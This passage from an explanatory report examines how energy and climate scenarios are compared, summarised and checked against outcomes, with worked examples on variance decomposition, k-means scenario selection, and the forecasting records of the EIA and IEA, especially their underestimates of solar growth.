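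Zhang also reports a 90% confidence interval of 27 to 38 years for the median time of 33 years. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which means drawing 126 scenarios from the set at random, with repeats allowed, recalculating the median, then repeating the process 5,000 times. The 126 scenarios come from a planned grid of storylines, climate targets and models. The interval would be meaningful if they were instead random draws from a larger population of futures. If every team had submitted four copies of each scenario, the median would be the same and the interval about half as wide, although the copies would add no information.

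### Is it the model or the assumptions?

Two scenarios with the same storyline and target can still differ because different models produced them. An analyst can measure this difference only if several models run the same cases. Suppose two models each calculate how much CO2 the world captures and stores in 2050, in Gt a year, under two targets.

| | 2 °C target | 1.5 °C target | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
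| Model X | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Model Y | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Average | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |

The variance, the average squared distance from 5.5, is 8.75. Replacing each result with its model's average, 3 or 8, gives a variance of 6.25, so the choice of model accounts for 71% of the total. Replacing each result with its target's average gives 2.25, or 26%. The remaining 3% arises because the stricter target adds 2 Gt in Model X but 4 Gt in Model Y.

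Dekker and colleagues similarly divided the spread of published climate policy scenarios in *Spread in climate policy scenarios unravelled* (2023). They found that the climate target explained most of the spread in emissions, while differences between models explained most of the spread in individual renewable technologies. A ministry can therefore rely on a single model more safely for a national emissions path than for a solar target.

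The calculation needs a complete grid. If the database held only Model X's 2 °C run and Model Y's 1.5 °C run, the analyst could not tell how much of the 8 Gt difference came from the model and how much from the temperature target. Databases that gather scenarios from many sources are missing many such combinations, and Guivarch and colleagues consider variance methods unsuitable for them. Regression can estimate the separate effects, but its results may reflect which scenarios the set happens to contain.

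The same scenario can look harder or easier to achieve depending on which model runs it. Beath, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *An exploration and evaluation framework for climate change mitigation scenarios*, scored three models' versions of one 1.5 °C scenario on measures such as cost, fairness between regions and damage to the environment. The REMIND version looked harder to achieve than the IMAGE and WITCH versions on most measures, especially cost.

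### Comparing models with and without shared inputs

If the organisers of a model comparison harmonise the inputs, any remaining differences come mostly from how the models work, but agreement may reflect the shared inputs. If each team keeps its own inputs, agreement is more convincing, but nobody can tell which input caused a disagreement.

*Planning for climate neutrality in the Nordic power sector* (Fejzic, Usher and colleagues, 2026) compares eight models of electricity in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden for 2030, 2040 and 2050, without changing their inputs. The teams picked existing climate-neutrality scenarios instead of running new ones and converted the results to common units and definitions, which is roughly what a civil servant comparing eight reports would have to do.

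The clearest agreement among the eight models is on wind power, which makes up more than half of generating capacity by 2050, with about 40% onshore and 12% offshore. But the models are not all independent. Two are versions of the same framework, Balmorel, and another, Backbone-NEM, takes its installed capacity from a European planning scenario and only calculates how to operate it. In five models, onshore wind also reached its assumed limit in at least one country, so the amount built partly reflects an estimate of available land. The 40% figure is therefore not persuasive, but the finding that wind will dominate still is, because several models produced it under different assumptions.

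The results from all the models also include no new nuclear plants. This agreement is much weaker evidence, because several of the models forbid new plants in line with national policy. The team behind one of these, LUT-ESTM, says that lifting the ban would change little, since new plants cost too much. Most of the models also leave out small modular reactors. Fejzic and colleagues rightly decline to draw a general conclusion about nuclear power.

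Results for carbon capture vary widely. Only three models have country-level figures, and IFE-TIMES-Norway captures far more than the others because its scenario makes hydrogen from natural gas for export and stores the CO2. The meaning of "net zero" also varies, with some models still having emissions in 2050, others reaching exactly zero, and a few going below it. OSeMBE goes below zero by burning biomass and storing the CO2, which looks especially attractive in a model with no large-scale energy storage or hydrogen and no emissions outside the power sector. An average of the eight emissions figures would mix different definitions of the goal.

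Fejzic and colleagues suggest following up with more controlled comparisons. Suppose two models project 3 and 9 million tonnes of stored CO2, then 5 and 7 million tonnes once they use the same technology costs. The different cost assumptions explain 4 of the original 6 million tonnes of difference, and the remaining 2 come from other inputs or the models' structure. Repeating this for each input takes many runs, so it makes sense to start with the results that would change a decision.

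### Comparing outlooks from different organisations

Outlooks from energy agencies and oil companies can also be hard to compare because they may count primary energy differently. *Primary energy* is energy before losses in power stations, and there are two common ways to count wind power in it. One counts the electricity itself, and the other counts the fossil fuel that a power station would have needed to produce that electricity. Suppose a country uses 60 EJ of fossil fuels and generates 10 EJ of wind power. Wind's share of primary energy is 14% by the first method and, if power stations are 40% efficient, 29% by the second. Two outlooks could therefore report very different wind shares for the same energy system.

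Raimi and colleagues, at the research institute Resources for the Future, put 15 scenarios from eight organisations on a common basis as far as they could. Their notes list differences that remain:

- The IEA includes electricity that wind and solar farms could have produced but that grid operators turned away. The others leave it out.
- ExxonMobil's gas demand includes gas that producers burn off at the well.
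- Most organisations count fuel for international ships and planes in the region that supplies it. The IEA and the Institute of Energy Economics, Japan (IEEJ) do not.

These differences matter little for a world total but can matter a lot for a region with a large port or a small gas market.

The data for the starting year also need checking. According to the IEF, in January 2026 the IEA put world oil demand in 2025 at 104.0 million barrels a day, OPEC at 105.1 million and the EIA at 103.7 million. The highest and lowest estimates differ by 1.45 million barrels a day, which is more than any of the three expected demand to grow that year. For Russia, the IEA's estimate is 3.5 million barrels a day and OPEC's is 4.0 million.

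Suppose that one outlook has oil use rising from 104 to 108 million barrels a day by 2035 and another has it rising from 106 to 108. Both reach the same level in 2035, but growth in the first is twice that in the second. Harmonising the second outlook to start at 104 lowers its 2035 level to about 106, which makes the difference in growth visible. Here too the analyst should keep the original available, since the gap between the starting levels may reflect a real dispute about how much oil people use today.

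Comparisons also depend on which scenarios the organisers include and how they group them. Raimi and colleagues generally left out 1.5 °C scenarios, partly because BNEF and Equinor had reused theirs from earlier years. The IEF included such scenarios, which partly explains why its range for total energy demand in 2050 is so wide, from about 150 to 470 million barrels of oil equivalent a day. Raimi and colleagues also grouped some scenarios by their emissions path instead of their policy assumptions. This makes charts easier to read, but scenarios in the same group then have similar emissions partly because they were sorted that way. Even so, CO2 emissions in the "evolving policies" group fall by anywhere from 6% to 62% by 2050.

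Outlooks from the same year can also include different laws. The IEEJ's 2025 Reference scenario does not appear to include that year's cuts in US support for renewables, and raises its projection for wind and solar in North America compared with 2022. The IEA's Stated Policies Scenario lowers its projection. The simplest explanation for this difference is the cut-off date for policies, rather than rival views of the technology.

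### Choosing a few scenarios to represent many

Few people can use hundreds of scenarios, so analysts often pick a handful. IPCC authors have mostly chosen their illustrative scenarios by discussion. A numerical rule is easier for outsiders to check, but it has to suit the purpose. A finance ministry may want typical examples of different strategies, while a bank testing its loans may want extreme scenarios.

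Beath, Mittal and colleagues looked for contrasting 1.5 °C scenarios. They scored each one from 0 to 1 on seven measures, with higher scores meaning greater difficulty: cost, use of scarce minerals, environmental damage, fairness between regions, society's resilience, near-term robustness and the speed of social change. The *k-means* algorithm then sorted the scenarios into groups. It starts with a trial centre for each group, assigns every scenario to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The team used a standard test to choose four groups, then selected the scenario closest to each centre.

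| Model | Energy use and supply | CO2 removal in 2050 | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| REMIND 2.1 | Demand grows strongly after 2050, met mainly by renewables | About 6 Gt | Moderate to high on most measures, but low near-term risk |
| IMAGE 3.2 | Demand falls until 2045; fossil fuels with carbon capture supplement renewables | About 10 Gt | Environmental damage |
| REMIND 1.7 | Demand dips until 2040, then climbs fast, met by renewables | About 9 Gt | Cost, resilience and unfairness between regions |
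| MESSAGEix 1.1 | Demand falls until 2040, then reaches about 150% of today's level by 2100 | 4.5 Gt | Moderate, for resilience and the environment |

The four scenarios contrast with one another, but they represent only the 102 of 230 scenarios that reported the data the scores require. Those 102 came from four models. REMIND supplied 49 and WITCH only 6, so it is unsurprising that two of the four chosen scenarios come from REMIND and none from WITCH. All four scenarios also include removing at least 4.5 Gt of CO2 a year by 2050. A minister who saw only these might think that limiting warming to 1.5 °C requires large-scale removal, although other published scenarios rely on it much less.

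Each score depends on the other scenarios in the set, so one extremely expensive scenario would push every other cost score towards zero and might change the groups. Some measures also overlap. Scores for fairness and near-term robustness have a correlation of 0.77, partly because both are defined in part by how much of the remaining carbon budget countries use by 2030.

Choosing the scenario nearest to the centre of each group favours typical cases. Suppose six scenarios reach net zero in 2050, 2052, 2054, 2070, 2078 and 2086. Grouping the first three and the last three gives centres at 2052 and 2078, so this rule selects those two scenarios. It leaves out the 2086 scenario, which a company needs if it wants to know whether its plan would survive a very late transition. Other methods select the scenarios that differ most from one another, but Guivarch and colleagues warn that these methods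 tend to pick outliers, including scenarios that are unusual because they are flawed.

The same scores can show what a set lacks. For each pair of measures, Beath, Mittal and colleagues counted the scenarios that were among the easiest 20% on both. None of the 102 scenarios met that test for fairness between regions and resilience. If the two measures were unrelated, about four would do so by chance, so the absence is suggestive but not conclusive. Such a scenario may be impossible in these models, or nobody may have tried to build one. A modelling team could find out by trying to run it.

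## Checking old scenarios against what happened

It can take decades to see which of two scenarios for 2050 is closer to what happens, but older scenarios cover years that have already passed. Checking them is harder than scoring a weather forecast because a scenario describes what would happen if certain conditions held, and usually some of them didn't.

### Splitting a miss into its causes

Suppose a model projected that a country would use 100 units of electricity in 2025, and the country used 130. The analyst reruns the same model with the incomes, fuel prices and laws that actually occurred, and gets 120. Wrong inputs therefore explain 20 of the 30 missing units, and the model explains the other 10. In general:

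Outcome − projection = (rerun − projection) + (outcome − rerun)

The first bracket is the error from the inputs and the second is the error from the model. *Long-term electricity market agent based model validation using genetic algorithm based optimization* (2020) credits this approach to the energy researcher Koomey and colleagues.

Rerunning a model with the actual inputs can also show that a projection was accurate only by luck. If the model projected 100, the outcome was 102 and the rerun gives 130, then errors in the inputs lowered the projection by 30 and errors in the model raised it by 28. The projection was off by only 2 because these errors nearly cancelled.

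The analyst has to decide what counts as an input, and the choice can make the model look more accurate than it was. In the first example, suppose the rerun also uses the actual cost of solar panels and gives 128. The model's share of the miss then shrinks from 10 to 2. That is fair if the modellers took solar costs from an outside source, but if the model was supposed to calculate them, the rerun leaves out its error in doing so. The analyst must also leave the old equations unchanged, since adjusting them to fit 2025 would produce a match without testing the original model.

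Reruns are rare because they require a working copy of the old model. Most retrospectives only compare projections with outcomes, which shows how large the errors were but not what caused them. For example, a 2002 study by Craig and colleagues found that 1970s forecasts of electricity demand had not allowed for shocks such as the oil crises, which made energy use more efficient. Rerunning those models with actual oil prices would have shown whether they could reproduce the change in efficiency.

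### The US Annual Energy Outlook

EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) compares projections made since 2005 with what happened in the United States. It charts 15 quantities, and its data file covers most of the alternative cases as well as the baseline.

Americans used less energy than EIA had projected, and total use has stayed roughly flat since the mid-2000s. Coal use and output fell faster than projected, and coal and gas prices were generally lower. Oil, gas, wind and solar output all grew faster than projected. Nuclear output and electricity prices stayed fairly close to the projections.

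EIA blames its overestimates of energy use partly on its rule of assuming that current law stays fixed, because later laws usually made energy use more efficient. The same rule lowered its projections for wind and solar, since Congress repeatedly extended tax credits that were due to expire. These are errors in the policy assumptions, so they don't count against the model. The shale boom is harder to judge, because drillers improved their methods faster than the modellers assumed. In some years, gas output exceeded the projection in the scenario EIA had designed to show abundant supply.

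The new edition gives no average errors, but EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) does. It covers Outlook editions from 1994 onwards (from 2007 for power generation) and outcomes up to 2021. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the percentage errors, measured a given number of years after an edition's first projected year.

| Quantity | Average miss | Projections that were too high | Spread after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
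|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear generation | 4% | 63% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Electricity sales | 7% | 71% | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| Total energy use | 9% | 81% | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| CO2 emissions from energy | 15% | 80% | 3% | 7% | 12% |
| Crude oil production | 19% | 32% | 6% | 16% | 21% |
| Wind generation | 29% | 16% | 12% | 23% | 15% |
| Coal use | 36% | 80% | 5% | 21% | 41% |
| Solar generation | 46% | 20% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
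| Coal-fired generation | 49% | 98% | 6% | 18% | 25% |
| Net petroleum imports | 488% | 74% | 117% | 409% | 1,137% |

Projections are most accurate for quantities that change slowly. Nuclear plants run steadily for decades, and households and factories keep expensive equipment for many years. Oil prices, at 46%, were about as hard to project as solar generation.

Two rows in the table are misleading. The percentage error for petroleum imports is so large partly because actual net imports fell to around zero. An error of 5 units is 5% of 100 but 500% of 1. For net imports, the error in barrels is more useful.

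The spread in the solar row is small because almost all the ten-year projections were wrong by a similar amount, which makes them look more reliable than those for total energy use. If three editions project 10, 12 and 14 units and the outcome is 100, the errors are −90%, −88% and −86%. Their spread is only about 2 points, although every projection was far too low. A retrospective should therefore publish the average error, with its sign, next to the spread.

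The text of official retrospectives also needs checking against their tables. The 2022 retrospective describes the projections for gas-fired generation as about 20% too high, but its table shows that 92% of them were too low.

Some of the error in projected energy use came from the assumed economic growth. EIA's 2007 edition assumed average growth of 2.95% a year from 2006 to 2021, but actual growth averaged 1.67%. By 2021 the assumed economy was 22% larger than the real one. Rerunning the 2007 model with the actual growth rate would show how much of the error came from this assumption, but the retrospectives include no such runs.

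### Three decades of the World Energy Outlook

In *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?* (2025), Lopez and colleagues at LUT University in Finland compared the IEA's outlooks from 1993 to 2022 with what happened worldwide. Three of the researchers summarised the study in pv magazine, and Pielke interpreted its data separately in *Hits and Misses* (2025). In both accounts, the outlooks had projected total energy demand well and solar power very badly.

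| Edition | Solar projection | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 180 GW installed in total by 2024 | The world passed 180 GW by January 2015 and had about 2,000 GW at the end of 2024 |
| 2015, main scenario | Yearly additions stay below their 2013 level until at least 2035 | 593 GW added in 2024 alone |
| 2018, main scenario | Yearly additions shrink to 90 GW by 2035 | As above, more than six times that rate |
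| 2022, Net Zero scenario | Yearly additions peak at 657 GW in 2040 | Additions in 2024 were already 90% of that peak |

The 2010 and 2015 projections come from *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*, a pv magazine report on a campaign group that criticises the IEA. The 2018 projection comes from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

The LUT researchers also criticise the Net Zero scenario for having only 15.5 TW of solar panels in 2050, against 63.4 TW in their own modelling. Both figures are projections, so the gap should not count as an IEA error. The group has long argued for an energy system run entirely on renewables, so its record of the IEA's past misses is better evidence than its view of 2050.

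For coal-fired power, Pielke found that the IEA outlooks of 2006 to 2008 projected a massive increase, at about the time other modellers were preparing RCP8.5. The IEA had cut the projection substantially by 2010 and cut it sharply again in the 2020–2022 editions. But Evans reports that the 2025 edition raised projected near-term coal use by around 6%.

The accuracy of the IEA's wind projections is disputed. Fatih Birol, the agency's executive director, said in 2015 that its projections for wind and hydropower had been "on the dot". Teske reviewed the projections published from 2000 to 2020 and found that they underestimated renewables generally and left out offshore wind until it was already supplying significant amounts of electricity.

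The outlooks also did fairly well on CO2 emissions, at least in the early years. Editions from 1994 to 2004 came close to the actual growth in both world energy demand and energy emissions up to 2010. The big exception was China, where energy demand reached in 2010 the level that the 2004 edition had projected for 2030. Electricity demand grew much faster than projected in China and more slowly than projected elsewhere, so the two errors partly cancelled in the world total.

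Pielke also compares outcomes with the IEA's target-driven scenarios, in which energy demand levels off from about 2020 and nuclear power grows quickly. Neither happened, but these scenarios only describe a way to reach a goal, so the mismatch is not a forecasting error.

### Why the solar projections were so low

Birol replied in 2015 that the IEA bases its projections on government support at the time, so they rise when support rises. He added that solar supplied only 0.1% of the world's energy and that the figures in the IEA's climate-driven scenario, which assumes strong support, were correct. Ten years later he still stressed that the agency's scenarios are not forecasts, according to PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar*.

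The reply is sound in principle, because a scenario isn't tested if its conditions never hold. But solar also grew more than the target-driven scenarios projected, by a wide margin according to Pielke. Those scenarios assume more climate policy than governments adopted, so weak policy assumptions can't fully explain the gap. Governments may have supported solar in particular more than the IEA expected, but only rerunning the scenarios with the actual subsidies could settle that.

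Critics offer other explanations. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey noticed that each new edition raised the starting point to match the latest data, then held yearly additions roughly constant. De Vos and de Jager had described much the same pattern in *World Energy Outlook Underestimates Renewables* (2014): projections for wind and solar rose in every edition from 2006, but projected growth always levelled off.

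Koomey argues that the IEA treated policy as the main driver of solar power and did not carry falling costs through to its projections. The cost of panels has historically fallen by 20–25% with each doubling of cumulative capacity. Suppose the world has 400 GW of panels and adds 100 GW a year for 20 years. Cumulative capacity grows sixfold, or 2.6 doublings, so the cost falls by 44–52%. Modelers who hold annual additions constant while the cost falls by about half need to explain why demand would not grow.

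Limits on growth inside the model are one possible explanation. Koomey suspects that the IEA's model caps the share of variable power to reflect the difficulty of running a grid on it. He has no direct evidence of this, but he and his colleagues once found three layers of such limits in the EIA's model. The modellers had used fixed limits, which no policy could change, in place of knowledge about grids, so the model kept wind power out even when Koomey and his colleagues added a high carbon tax.

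The assumption that policies would expire explains part of the EIA's error but less of the IEA's. The IEA's main scenario at the time assumed that expiring policies would be renewed, and it still projected flat solar additions.

Extending the trend would also have given the wrong answer. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) calculated that if solar power kept growing by 42.5% a year, as it had for 30 years, it would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027. Wind and solar together supplied less than 20% of the world's electricity in 2024, so solar cannot reach 20% of all energy by 2027. The paper presented the calculation as an illustration, with caveats. Actual growth was between the IEA's flat line and the exponential curve.

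### How much credit the good results deserve

Accurate projections of world energy demand for most of three decades were useful to anyone planning oil or gas supply. In his 2019 open letter, *Committed to a secure and sustainable energy future for all*, Birol also pointed out that the IEA had warned ten years earlier that emissions would keep rising without much stronger policy, and they did.

Both results were fairly easy to get, though. World energy demand has grown in almost a straight line, interrupted only by the financial crisis and the pandemic, so extending the past trend would have predicted it nearly as well. To show that a model adds something, the analyst has to compare its projections with those of a simple rule.

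Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, compared US energy outlooks published from 2003 to 2014 with what happened for 18 quantities. The simplest forecast, no change from the current year, beat the outlooks for 10 of them. Electricity sales and several other quantities stopped growing in that decade, which favored this forecast. Extending a straight line through the previous seven years clearly beat the outlooks for eight quantities, but the researchers chose seven years because it worked best in the test period, which a forecaster in 2003 could not have known.

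### Ranges built from past errors

Kaack and colleagues used the errors in past outlooks to draw an uncertainty range around a new one, assuming it would be about as wrong as the old ones were the same number of years ahead. They tested this method by estimating the ranges from earlier data and scoring them on later outcomes.

The method that worked best most often is a normal curve centred on the published projection, with the standard deviation of the past errors. The errors are percentages of the actual value, so:

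Actual value = projection / (1 + error)

Suppose a new outlook projects electricity sales of 5,000 billion kWh ten years from now. The spread for that horizon is 8.6%, so there is about a two-thirds chance that sales will be between 5,000 / 1.086 = 4,600 and 5,000 / 0.914 = 5,470 billion kWh.

The outlooks' own scenarios gave far narrower ranges. On average, only 14% of the actual values fell between the highest and lowest scenarios. EIA does not assign a probability to that range, because each scenario varies only a few assumptions to show their effects. But a reader who took the scenarios as the limits of what could happen would usually have been wrong.

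The researchers also tried correcting each new projection for the average error of the old ones. This made the projections worse for most quantities, because the direction of the errors kept changing. Coal production and household energy use were the exceptions. Solar power was not among the 18 quantities, but its errors were in the same direction for years, so a correction would probably have helped.

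EIA adopted part of the method. Its 2022 retrospective gives the spread for every horizon up to 15 years, and the figures in the table above come from there. The 2026 edition has no table of spreads, so analysts who want a range must now calculate it from the data file.

In the master's thesis *Quantifying Uncertainty in Energy Forecasting*, Agovic (2026) applied the approach to EIA's short-term forecasts, which look up to two years ahead. Here the normal curve did worse than using the past errors directly, especially for prices, because it understates how often extreme price spikes occur. The short-term forecasts consistently overestimated solar capacity, whereas the long-term outlooks underestimated it. Developers often finish projects late, which could explain the overestimates. Applying the long-term correction to next year's forecast would make that forecast worse.

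### What a good record proves about the next 30 years

A good record shows that a model works under conditions like those in the years it was checked on. For example, in the mid-2000s, EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* put the average error in EIA's projections at about 5% for domestic crude production and 4–6% for net petroleum imports. Then shale drilling spread, and by the 2022 edition the averages had risen to 19% and 488%, with no sign in the earlier record that this would happen.

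No record of past projections covers 30 years. None of the US outlooks from the 1990s ran 25 years ahead, and the longest horizon in EIA's table of spreads is 15 years. Successive editions also share most of their model and assumptions, so if twenty editions all missed the shale boom, their errors are closer to one independent error than to twenty.

A model that projected energy demand well from 1995 to 2022 was tested mostly under modest climate policy. Its accuracy is some evidence that its baseline projection for 2035 is reliable, but very little evidence about its estimates of the cost of reaching net zero.

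If projections repeat an error for a decade after critics point it out, as they did with solar, the next edition probably contains it too. A planner could reasonably raise the solar figures, or at least ask the modellers what they have changed. But since 2015 EIA has significantly revised how its model treats renewables, so this evidence also goes out of date.

### When the scenario changes the policy

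Retrospectives don't account for the effect of scenarios on what happens, but governments and companies read scenarios and act on them. Suppose a ministry publishes a baseline in which emissions rise from 100 to 130 if parliament does nothing, and parliament responds by passing a law that holds them at 100. A retrospective would record an error of 30%, although the baseline served its purpose by prompting the law.

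A scenario can also help bring about what it describes. If a grid company plans for the low solar growth in an official outlook and builds few new lines, developers wait years for connections and solar does grow slowly. The outlook would then look accurate in retrospect. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (2021) treats long-term scenarios as shared expectations that can shape outcomes in this way, and it cites earlier work on whether low projections from the IEA held back renewable energy.

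Campaigners are sure that the outlooks influenced investment. Hans-Josef Fell, president of the Energy Watch Group, blamed them for heavy investment in fossil fuels and nuclear power. On the other side, the American critics who wanted the Current Policies Scenario back also assumed that the outlooks steer investment. Birol wrote his 2019 letter in reply to people who thought the outlooks did too little for the climate.

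This shows that people on both sides believe the outlooks have influence, but it doesn't show that they do. Solar power grew many times faster than the IEA projected, so the low projections did not stop it, though it might have grown even faster without them. Nobody can rerun the past with a different outlook, but a researcher could look for planning documents, loan decisions or grid plans that took their solar figures from the IEA, and check whether higher figures would have changed those decisions.
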